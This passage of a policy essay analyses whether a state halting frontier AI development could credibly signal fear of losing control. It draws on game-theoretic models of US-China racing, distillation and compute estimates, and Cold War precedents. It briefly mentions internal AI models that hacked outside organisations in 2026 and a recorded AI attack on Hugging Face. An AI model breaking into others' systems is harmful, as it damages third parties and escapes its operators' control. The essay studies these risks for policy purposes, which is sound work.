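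Some domestic rules raise the risk of catastrophe when a rival is racing to catch up. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that makes researchers work with models several months old. If the rival is ignored, the ceiling cuts the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the older-model rule cuts it to 68 percent. With the rival racing, the ceiling raises the overall chance from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, so an unrestrained rival has time to catch up at that level. A rule that fixes research at 5 percent of compute and safety at 25 percent spreads the delay over the whole period and lowers the overall chance to 41 percent.

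These figures come from a November 2026 working paper by one economist, Gan, and rest on assumed inputs. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the output. In the simulation, the follower never reacts to the leader, and compute grows at the same rate whatever either country decides, although a real pause might well discourage investment. A reader can check the catch-up formula by hand, but whether it describes China depends on how far behind China is and how much it borrows from the leader.

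### How far behind China is, and how much it borrows

The usual figure for China's lag behind the United States is an average of seven months, from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmark scores into one capabilities index. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model and calculated how long ago the best American model was no better than it. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025. A newer Epoch comparison of one Chinese and one American model, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, found a gap of six to seven months.

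Some other estimates are higher and some are lower. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. The Hindustan Times article puts the gap at three to six months. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2026 that the gap might grow to nine months as Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American labs tightened their defences against distillation.

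Public release dates probably understate the American lead. Noahpinion notes that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in January 2026 and began using it internally in February, but did not release a preview until April because of cybersecurity concerns. ChinaTalk adds about two months to Epoch's average to account for such delays. All of these figures also measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. That equals the time China would need to catch up if the United States halted only if China borrows nothing.

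ChinaTalk takes its estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from distillation (training on the outputs of American models) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. On past trends, that advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months. IFP calculates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, based partly on experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model. ChinaTalk calls this evidence useful but scarce. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also uses a ratio of 16 to 1, but it compares the two countries as wholes, so it doesn't independently confirm IFP's estimate for the labs.

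Other analysts agree that borrowing matters a lot but disagree on how much. Saif Khan, a Washington analyst quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thinks that without distillation the lag could almost double, to somewhat under six to 12 months. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a lead of years if Washington fully cuts off access to American chips, models and chipmaking tools. Anthropic suggests that 12 to 24 months is possible, but it has a commercial interest in stopping Chinese companies from copying its models. ChinaTalk suspects that IFP's 6.5 months is too low because it covers only distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more cautious. It describes the benefits as very uneven, large for a capability the copying lab doesn't yet know how to train and modest elsewhere.

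Another explanation for China's progress is that its labs do more with less compute. Epoch AI lists three ways for such labs to keep up: innovating faster than labs with more compute, replicating those labs' innovations, and training on their models' outputs. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking. In Gan's terms, it raises *a*, while the other two belong to *δ*. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs innovate faster, since labs with more compute can run more experiments.

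Gan's baseline follower is probably too weak to represent China. Its own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would produce, whereas IFP's ratio gives Chinese labs about 6 percent. The 6 percent figure is close to the second row of the table, where catch-up takes about nine months instead of 12. This comparison is rough, because the labs may divide their compute between research and customers differently. The equal-compute case, where catch-up takes 4.4 months, looks unlikely. Epoch AI describes major bottlenecks in China's domestic supply of compute and notes that Huawei's newest chip-linking technology has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

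Diffusion might also fade less than Gan assumes. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep what they learn from each generation of American models, just as AI is beginning to speed up AI research. MiniMax, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of distillation, says its M2.7 model helped train itself. Gan's fuller version accounts for part of this, since the follower's research becomes more productive as its models improve. But if a follower copies a model that is good at AI research, it could close the last part of the gap much faster than the formula implies.

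Anthropic and OpenAI have begun hiding their models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests, which is a rough test of how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, or training on another model's outputs. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99 percent less data, although it expects them to find ways around the new measures. ChinaTalk adds that hiding the reasoning does little to protect coding ability, because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's machine has to show each action, and a rival can train on those actions. If Chinese labs do fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much distillation had been helping them, because they are also losing access to rented chips.

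### Limiting inputs or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares two ways the United States might slow down. Washington could limit labs' inputs to progress, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. Or it could let labs keep building but require them to test each new model and wait longer before releasing it.

ChinaTalk expects limits on inputs to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a lab that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than the size of the cut suggests. As a rough check using IFP's figures, each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months if a 16-to-1 ratio, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months. How much lead remains after a cut depends on whether copying lets Chinese labs recover half of the lead or a fixed 6.5 months.

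| Compute the American labs keep | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if copying recovers half | Lead left if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

Recovering half seems more likely, since a smaller gap leaves less to copy, but nobody has measured it. On either assumption, the United States could give up half its compute and stay ahead.

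Delaying releases is even safer for the leader. Suppose copying saves Chinese labs about six months, and American labs hold their models for six months longer. The Chinese labs then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably hold and might even widen. In its view, delayed release doesn't count as slowing AI down, because capabilities inside the labs grow as fast as before.

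Delaying the release of AI models is weak evidence that a government fears losing control of them. The models that hacked outside organisations in 2026 were internal, so a rule about release would have left them running. A leading state without that fear might still delay release, because it would lose some sales but keep its best models for its own use and hide them from competitors. A rival watching from outside would also struggle to tell whether the leader was testing a finished model or had stopped building.

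### A slowdown that costs little also proves little

If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could slow down considerably, and for months, without handing China the lead. That would weaken the third step of the dilemma, that a rival can take what a restrained state gives up. But a government that isn't afraid could slow down just as safely, so the safer a slowdown is, the less a rival can learn from it about whether the government is afraid.

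In the worked example, each month of slowing lowered the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, and an unafraid state gave up after 5.3 months. If drafting makes the slowdown safer, so that each month lowers the chance by only half a point, an unafraid state loses 0.475 a month and will keep up a deception worth 10 for 21 months. The rival catches up after 12 months, so a slowdown this safe can't convince it in time. For an unafraid state to give up within 12 months, a slowdown has to lower the chance of winning by at least 0.9 points a month.

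The risk of a real halt would grow with each month. In Gan's model, a leader with 12 months of catch-up time uses up one of them for each month it stops, so it is still comfortably ahead after the first month and level with its rival after the twelfth. Almost any state could safely stop for the first few months, so the later months provide most of the evidence that it fears AI. A mistake about the rival also does the most harm in those months. A government that planned an 11-month halt using Gan's baseline would be overtaken in the tenth month if the second row of the table were correct. Because nobody knows the catch-up time, a long halt is risky even when the best estimate is that it is safe, and a state that sees little danger in AI has less reason to take that risk.

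For a halt to work as a signal, the lead a government thinks it is giving up matters more than the lead it actually gives up. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Officials who believed this would see even a three-month halt as a serious sacrifice, and a rival that knew they believed it could learn something from the halt. Officials persuaded by ChinaTalk would think they were giving up much less. This is a problem for anyone who wants a slowdown both to pass at home and to convince a rival, because the best argument for it in Washington is that the United States would keep its lead, and Beijing may find the slowdown less convincing after reading that argument.

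Protecting the lead while slowing down has a similar effect. In Gan's simulation, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, and the longer pause this allows lowers the risk of catastrophe from 29 to 18 percent. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months. Both a frightened leader and an unafraid one that simply wants to stay ahead have good reason to want these measures, so a rival cut off from chips and models during an American "pause" could reasonably suspect the second motive.

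### When the follower stops first

China could also try to prove its fear by halting. It has less to lose than a leader would, because a follower can later regain much of the lost ground by copying. Gan's formula implies this, although Gan does not discuss the case. In the simple version with 80 percent diffusion, the gap settles at six months while both countries advance. If China stopped for six months, the gap would grow to 12 months, but China would then have more to copy. Within a year of resuming, it would be about seven months behind and would have recovered four fifths of the ground it lost.

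An unafraid China would therefore lose little by halting temporarily, and it might gain a lot if Washington responded by slowing down or easing its chip controls. It would lose more if the race were nearly over, since the United States might finish before China could recover. It would also lose more if American labs had blocked distillation, because catching up would then be much harder.

How much Beijing would give up by slowing down also depends on what it wants from AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) and are developing everything from chips to applications. If so, by halting the training of the most powerful models, Beijing would give up something it values less than Washington does. Stopping the construction of data centres or the spread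 of AI through industry would be a larger sacrifice, though Beijing could fear loss of control without wanting to stop either.

American officials would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that China's labs had run short of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese lab, has delayed releases for that reason. If a lab couldn't have trained its next model on time anyway, announcing a halt would be no sacrifice.

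China would gain little safety by stopping alone, even if it feared AI. In Gan's simulation, most of the danger comes from the leader. The chance of catastrophe is 80 percent when both the leader and the follower race, and 75 percent when the leader races with no follower. A terrified Chinese government might reasonably decide that a halt was not worth even a modest loss of position, so its continued development would be weak evidence about what it believes.

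A Chinese ban on distilling American models might be a stronger signal than a short halt, because China would give up the means of catching up and American companies could check part of its compliance. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, and it could see whether that traffic stopped. But the offer loses value as American defences improve. If Anthropic really has cut this collection by 90 percent or more, Beijing would be promising to give up access it has already largely lost.

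## What a rival does once it believes the fear

A signal of fear can be believed and still leave its sender worse off. If a rival accepts that a restrained government expects a race to end in catastrophe, it can also infer that the government has little reason to rejoin the race. A rival that shares the fear may welcome this, but one that doesn't may decide that it can race without the government responding.

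### Four games from one set of payoffs

Gan puts a value on each outcome for a country that must choose between pausing and racing. Survival is worth 1, and full control of advanced AI is worth another 4. The two countries share control equally if they both pause or both race, and a country that races alone takes all of it. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A catastrophe destroys the value of both survival and control. If *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the chances of catastrophe when neither country, one country or both countries race, a country's payoffs are

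- 3(1 − *p*₀) − 0.2 if both pause,
- 5(1 − *p*₁) − 0.8 if it races alone,
- 3(1 − *p*₂) − 0.8 if both race,
- (1 − *p*₁) − 0.2 if it pauses alone.

Gan sets the three risks at 10, 20 and 40 percent, which produces a prisoner's dilemma, and bases most of the analysis on that game. But the risks are beliefs, which can differ between governments. If the first risk stays at 10 percent, so that a joint pause is always worth 2.5, varying the other two produces three more games.

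| Game | Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best reply to a pause | Best reply to a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Race | Race |
| Stag hunt | 35% | 50% | 2.45 | 0.7 | 0.45 | Pause | Race |
| Chicken | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Race | Pause |
| Pausing always best | 35% | 70% | 2.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 | Pause | Pause |

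The stag hunt, also called the trust dilemma, is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. A government with these beliefs does whatever it expects its rival to do.

In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In this version, a government does the opposite of what it expects from its rival. It would keep going if the rival stopped, since it puts the danger from a single programme at only 20 percent. But it would stop if it expected the rival to keep going, because it thinks a race between two programmes would be worse than letting the rival win. Whichever side first convinces the other that it will not stop therefore gets its way.

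A government with the beliefs in the last row pauses whatever the rival does.

Two governments can hold different beliefs about the risk of racing. With these payoffs, a rival that is certain the other side will stay paused gets 2.5 from pausing. It gets 3.2 from racing if it puts the risk of racing alone at 20 percent, but 2.45 if it puts that risk at 35 percent, so racing is the better choice only when its estimate is below 34 percent. The fourth step of the dilemma, that a rival would want to take the position a restrained state gives up, is therefore true only of some rivals, depending on how dangerous they think their own programme would be with nobody racing against them.

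### Too frightened to resume

A restrained state can deter even a rival that would like to exploit it by threatening *snap-back*, a return to full-speed development if the rival does not slow down. A rival with the prisoner's-dilemma beliefs gets 3.2 if it races and the other side does not respond, 1.0 if it races and the other side resumes in time, and 2.5 from a joint pause. The threat can work even if the rival thinks a timely response is unlikely. If it puts the chance at *r*, racing is worth 3.2 − 2.2*r* to it, so pausing is better as long as *r* is at least 32 percent.

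It does have to be one the sender would want to carry out. Once the sender discovers that the rival is racing, a joint pause is no longer available, and it must choose between racing as well and staying paused alone. Gan's condition for resuming, with these values put in, is

2(1 − *p*₂) > 0.6 + (*p*₂ − *p*₁).

The left side is the half share of control that the sender would win back, multiplied by the chance of survival. The right side contains the extra cost of development and the extra risk to survival from having two programmes racing instead of one. Solving for *p*₂ gives *p*₂ < (1.4 + *p*₁)/3. A sender that puts the risk from a single racing programme at 20 percent will resume only if it puts the risk from a mutual race below about 53 percent.

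Above that figure, strong proof of fear destroys the threat of snap-back. Suppose the rival does not know whether a sender that has paused holds the stag-hunt beliefs, and so would resume, or the beliefs in the last row, and so would not. If the rival thinks the two equally likely, racing is worth 2.1 to it and it pauses. If the sender then accepts a longer and more painful halt to prove its sincerity, and the rival raises its estimate that the sender is the more frightened kind to 80 percent, racing is worth 2.76 and the rival races. If the sender really is that frightened, the rival has read the signal correctly, and the sender gets 0.45 instead of 2.5 as a result.

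Gan finds the same problem in the scenario behind the model, where a race that starts at the beginning of a joint pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a follower that cheats, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. This complicates the earlier finding that a leader's position is safest in the first months of a halt, because the leader is least willing to use its lead when that lead is largest.

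Too little fear doesn't help either. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in a race to 28 percent, the leader would restart from the first day, but the two countries gain so little from pausing that they would pay for the necessary monitoring for only about three days.

A government is therefore safest revealing a moderate level of fear. If it puts the risk of a single racing programme at 35 percent, it would keep a joint pause instead of exploiting it, and it would still resume against a cheat as long as it put the risk of a mutual race below 58 percent. It would lose nothing if a rival learned exactly what it believed. But restraint is a poor way to communicate moderation. A long halt that involves large sacrifices shows that a government has at least a certain level of fear, but it doesn't set an upper limit, which the threat of snap-back depends on.

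The 53 percent figure should not be taken too seriously. Gan says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

| Change to the payoffs | Sender resumes if it puts the risk of a mutual race below |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Control worth 8 instead of 4 | 72% |
| Survival worth 5 instead of 1 | 34% |
| Sender can win back only a quarter of control | 30% |

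The last row matters most in practice because a rival that has had months to close the gap leaves less for the sender to recover. A threat that was credible at the start of a halt can therefore become less credible as the rival catches up. By then, even a government that put the risk of a mutual race at 40 percent, Gan's starting figure, would stay paused.

Patell and Guest point out that governments change their minds and their leaders. This weakens any signal of fear, but it also strengthens the sender's threat to resume. A Chinese leader who was sure that one American president was too frightened to race would still have to consider the next one. A 32 percent chance that the United States would respond in time is enough to make pausing the better choice.

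### If the rival is afraid too

Katzke and Futerman reject the idea that a rival would want to exploit restraint. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces. If it could, they argue, the leading state would face two dangers besides losing control of the system. A nuclear-armed rival might attack before the project was finished, and the few people in charge of the system could overpower the rest of their own country. A rational and well-informed state would therefore rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first.

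Katzke and Futerman's payoffs show how strong they think this preference is. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 1 + *q*, so it holds back whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. With Gan's payoffs and the stag-hunt beliefs, the threshold is 83 percent, even though both games are stag hunts. The thresholds differ mostly because a joint pause is worth 8 points more than racing alone in Katzke and Futerman's table, but only 0.05 more in the stag hunt built from Gan's.

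If Katzke and Futerman's numbers are closer to the truth, a believed signal of fear mostly helps. The rival already wants a joint pause and worries only that the other side will race, so learning that the other side is terrified removes that worry. They also think that because the dangers are so extreme, states could accept imperfect checks on each other, and that the prospect of war may be enough to enforce an agreement.

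Their argument requires a frightened state that would still race if its rival did. They expect such a state because they follow realist theories of international relations, which treat being at an adversary's total mercy as a worst-case outcome, as bad as extinction. In Gan's formulas, this means that survival without any control is worth nothing. A sender with this view would resume development unless it put the risk of a mutual race above 70 percent, and even then, only the cost of development would make it hesitate.

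People have disagreed about whether losing to a rival is worse than risking catastrophe. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test vaporising the atmosphere. A government that shared Compton's priorities could not credibly threaten to resume AI development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang on the opposite attitude, expressed in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They worry that officials who think this way would accept a double-digit risk of losing control in order not to fall behind. That attitude is alarming in a government, but a rival would be foolish to exploit a pause by a government that held it. I guess that most governments are closer to the slogan than to Compton, though if a government had just halted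 its AI programme out of fear, that would be some evidence that it was closer to Compton.

The weak point in the trust-dilemma argument is the assumption that the rival is well informed. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a government thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if it doesn't. That government builds it, and so does a Chinese government with the same beliefs about the United States. Their case for restraint depends on each side expecting the other to hold back and on both seeing the same dangers, but they offer more argument than evidence that Beijing sees them.

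AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the case, adds advice that fits the problem of snap-back. It urges President Trump to force China to negotiate by taking a strong stand against attempts to build superintelligence, at home and abroad. A government that restrained its own companies while pressuring China's would show that it feared the technology without suggesting that it was ready to give way.

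### When pausing serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, examines when a state would pause for purely selfish reasons. In its model, a leader and a follower each choose to race or pause. Winning carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a state that raced and none for a state that paused. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when the winner takes all (*W* = 1). In a catastrophe, both states suffer a loss of *C*, which can exceed the value of winning. A pausing state is slower but can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to careful development than to a complete halt.

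Each state in the model has two thresholds for *C*, one above which it pauses if its rival pauses and one above which it pauses even if its rival races. The table applies the model's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the states know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence. In the unequal case, the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

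| State | Joins a pause if catastrophe costs more than | Pauses alone if catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | 1.6 times a win | 8.9 times a win |
| Leader | Always joins | 1.4 times a win |
| Follower | 3.6 times a win | 16.4 times a win |

The thresholds separate what the paper calls four worlds. Two equal states race if both think catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good ("Preemption"). Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, both would like a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to ("Trust"). Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever it expects the other to do ("Safe Harmony").

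When the states are unequal, another possible outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the follower races. If both think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as a win would be good, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, since it can go carefully and still expect to win 62 percent of the time. The follower races because the leader's caution has raised the follower's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Opponents of unilateral restraint fear this outcome. Here it occurs even though both states have the same opinion of the danger, because the follower has more to gain from taking the risk.

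States pause more readily when winning brings a smaller advantage or when they are less certain whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the follower joins a pause once catastrophe is 2.2 times as bad as winning is good, instead of 3.6 times. For equal states, doubling the uncertainty lowers the threshold for joining a pause from 1.6 to 0.8 and the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 2.2. States confident that they know how to build superintelligence are more inclined to sprint.

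*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* assumes that both states put the same cost on catastrophe, and leaves differing beliefs to later work. But each state's threshold depends only on its own estimate, so the model can also cover differing beliefs. If the leader puts the cost at 4 and the follower at 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. If the leader could persuade the follower of its own estimate, both would pause. The important question is then whether a signal of fear changes the follower's view of the technology, and not only its view of the leader.

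The preprint is optimistic on this point, arguing that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. It cites open letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order, the British AI safety summit and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence shows what Western publics, researchers and governments worried about in 2023 and 2024, and little of it indicates how Beijing would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of winning.

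### Dangerous or powerful

A leader that halts its AI programme out of fear shows the rival that people who know the technology well are frightened of it. The rival may decide that advanced AI is more dangerous than it had thought. It may also decide that AI is more powerful, because a disappointing technology probably would not have frightened the leader into giving up its lead.

The second conclusion could do real harm if China is not yet racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds no clear sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Washington has sometimes acted as if it were science fiction, repeatedly loosening its controls on selling advanced chips to China. But the paper warns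 that talk of a race could push China into one. That warning is about belligerent American rhetoric, and a halt made out of fear would send a very different message. Still, by giving up its own progress, Washington would prove that it takes superintelligence seriously, and that might end the complacency that has kept China out of the race.

Gan's payoffs can show how the two conclusions have opposite effects. A rival that has the prisoner's-dilemma beliefs and is sure the leader will stay paused will race. If the leader's fear persuades it only that the technology is dangerous, and it raises its estimate of the risk of racing alone from 20 to 35 percent, it pauses instead. If it also comes to think that control of advanced AI is worth 6 rather than 4, a joint pause is worth 3.4 and racing alone 3.75, so it races even though it sees more risk than before. It would then need to put the risk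 above 40 percent to prefer the pause. However large the prize becomes, a rival that puts the risk of racing alone above 55 percent will prefer the joint pause.

The usual warning about superintelligence implies both that it is dangerous and that it has military value. A government that explains its halt as Katzke and Futerman would, by pointing to the military power of an uncontrolled system, also tells its rival that a controlled version could defeat the rival's armed forces. Evidence of systems misbehaving, such as the record of the attack on Hugging Face that Toner wants to share with China, reveals more about danger and less about military value, although any intelligence service will be interested in an AI that can break into other people's computers.

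A rival convinced of the danger might also want to lead because of it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* discusses Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead partly so that it could spend some of its lead on safety. The paper objects that his plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead well. A Chinese official could easily adopt the same plan with the countries reversed, even though it would have the same flaws.

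### Moscow's germ weapons after 1969

One Cold War case looks like a rival exploiting unilateral restraint. On 25 November 1969 the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes this step as highly unusual and unanticipated. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. At about the same time, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a National Defense University paper, the Soviet government decided to set up a large programme that would use the new techniques of genetic engineering to create bacterial and viral strains. Moscow opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning biological weapons until 1971. It later joined the treaty and violated it for years.

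Soviet leaders may not have believed the announcement, which would complicate the story. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) describes an 890-page history of the Soviet programme, which suggests that American intelligence may have spread false stories of a secret American programme continuing after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. If so, Moscow was partly responding to an imagined arms race that American agencies had led it to believe in, and a state with stag-hunt beliefs would have responded the same way.

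Other facts suggest that the Soviet government wanted the weapons anyway. The history covers 65 years of Soviet work, so the programme was decades old when the Americans stopped. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the history does not definitively establish why Moscow pursued these weapons or whom it meant to target.

So the case is poor evidence that restraint invites exploitation, because a rival can exploit restraint only if it believes in it. It is better evidence that a government can fail to convince a rival even after destroying its stocks, particularly if its own intelligence services undermine the message. The American renunciation was also easier than an AI halt would be. The United States still had its nuclear weapons, so it could let the Soviet Union pull ahead in germ warfare without fearing for its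 survival, and it had little need to threaten to resume.

### The West and Gorbachev's cuts

Kydd applies his theory of reassurance to the strategy of Mikhail Gorbachev, who made two large concessions. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that he and Ronald Reagan signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A year later, Gorbachev asked for nothing in return when he announced at the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of their strength, and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe.

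Western governments were slow to respond. The new administration of George H. W. Bush spent its first months in 1989 reviewing policy, and some of its members suspected that Gorbachev wanted to divide the Western alliance, or merely to save money while the Soviet economy struggled. But nobody used the cuts to attack or to build up forces for an attack. In 1990 the two alliances signed a treaty that set equal limits on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe, which required far larger reductions in the east.

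Western aims explain much of this. NATO had feared a Soviet tank offensive for decades and did not want to start a war. When Gorbachev removed some of the tanks, he gave Western governments what they wanted most from him, and they had little use for the military advantage he was giving up. In terms of the four games, they preferred a joint reduction to an unanswered build-up.

His message also differed from a message of fear, because the cuts signalled to the West only that the Soviet Union did not mean to attack. The West had no reason to doubt that it would defend itself, and it still had thousands of nuclear warheads. A state can prove that it is peaceful without weakening its threat to fight back, but if it proves that it is terrified of an AI race, rivals may stop believing its threat to race.

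Even so, people could tell from Gorbachev's conduct what Moscow would do next, and they acted on it. In the same speech he said every nation should be free to choose its own path. Over the following year, crowds and opposition movements in Eastern Europe grew more confident that Soviet troops would not intervene, and one communist government after another fell. By the end of 1990 a united Germany belonged to NATO. Moscow's adversaries had not planned most of this, but they gained from it, and Gorbachev lost far more than the tanks he had offered. A government that halts its AI programme should probably expect its restraint to influence companies, allies and third countries as well as the rival it is trying to convince.

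How closely an AI leader would resemble Gorbachev depends on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it after it fell behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that analysts disagree. Some worry that a superintelligent system could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, a leader that stopped would give up an advantage but keep its nuclear deterrent, as the Soviet Union did, and its rival would have less to gain by racing on. If he is wrong, that deterrent would depend on the rival stopping too.

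## Ways a state can bind itself, compared by what they prove and what they risk

A government limiting its own AI development could cap the compute used to train a model, license developers, pay permanent inspectors, or hand some of its chips to another country as a guarantee. These measures differ in how willing a state that doesn't fear AI would be to adopt them, and in what a rival could gain from them.

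### Four kinds of cost

We can sort the ways a state binds itself by Quek's four kinds of signalling cost. A state incurs *sunk costs* at once and *installment costs* later, whatever else it does. It *ties its hands* when it arranges to suffer a loss, such as audience costs, if it breaks its word. It incurs *reducible costs* at once but can recover some of them by keeping its word.

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base on an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost.

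| Kind of cost | A possible AI measure | Would an unafraid state copy it? | What could a rival gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A law capping the compute used to train any model | Yes if the cap is loose; if it is tight, only until the lost ground outweighs the deception | The ground the state loses under the cap |
| Sunk | A licensing system for AI developers | Probably, if it grants licences quickly | Little, unless the regulator often refuses |
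| Installment | A permanent inspectorate | Probably, since it can cut the budget later | Technical secrets, if foreigners take part |
| Reducible | Chips held abroad, which the state forfeits if it breaks its limit | Less willingly, since it expects to lose them | The chips, if it can seize them or put pressure on the host |

A tight cap belongs in more than one row. The penalties for breaking it tie the government's hands, and the state also falls behind its rivals for as long as it complies. That loss is what could distinguish a fearful state from an unafraid one.

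Quek tested all four kinds of cost in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory, and that the threat cost X either nothing or 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Each participant saw one kind of cost at one level, then rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Rating when the threat cost 0 | When it cost 2 | When it cost 10 |
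|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs made a threat more believable when they were small, which suggests that a token limit on AI might not help at all. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and even at the highest level, the improvement over a threat with no cost could have been due to chance. But participants were judging threats between invented countries, and had to decide whether a country was willing to fight. Nobody has run the same test on promises to hold back, and officials reading a rival's AI policy would know far more about the rival than participants knew about these countries.

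### Licences and inspectors

CSET applied the four kinds to AI in October 2023. It listed public commitments to test models as a way to tie hands, licensing and registration as sunk costs, and tools that account for the AI chips in data centres as installment costs. Its example of a reducible cost was investment in AI models that are easier to interpret. Its three case studies cover military AI, democratic values in AI, and companies' release of language models, not how a government could prove that it feared losing control.

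In one of those case studies, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The study treats the delay as an installment cost and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off. This is a fair reading for a small company, since Anthropic gave up early sales that it could not recover. But Anthropic kept the model and could continue development, so the delay revealed more about its attitude to a commercial rush than about its fear of the technology.

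Governments have many reasons besides fear to adopt the measures on CSET's list. A licensing system helps a government find out what its companies are building, protect consumers and respond to accidents. A state that isn't afraid would want these benefits too, and it could quickly approve every application. Licensing becomes evidence of fear mainly when the regulator refuses a licence to one of the country's best developers and the refusal stands. The state then gives up progress, which matters far more than the expense of setting up the regulator.

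Creating an inspectorate proves little, because a later government can cut its budget. Quek distinguishes installment costs that the sender cannot escape, because stopping would be as expensive as continuing, from those it can stop paying. An inspectorate is of the second type, which needs some other mechanism to tie the sender's hands.

However, inspectors can make other limits more convincing. In the worked example, secret work let an unafraid state keep up a deception for twice as long, so inspectors who prevented secret work would halve the slowdown needed to convince a rival. But the rival would also have to trust the inspectors, and it has little reason to trust those who answer to the government they inspect.

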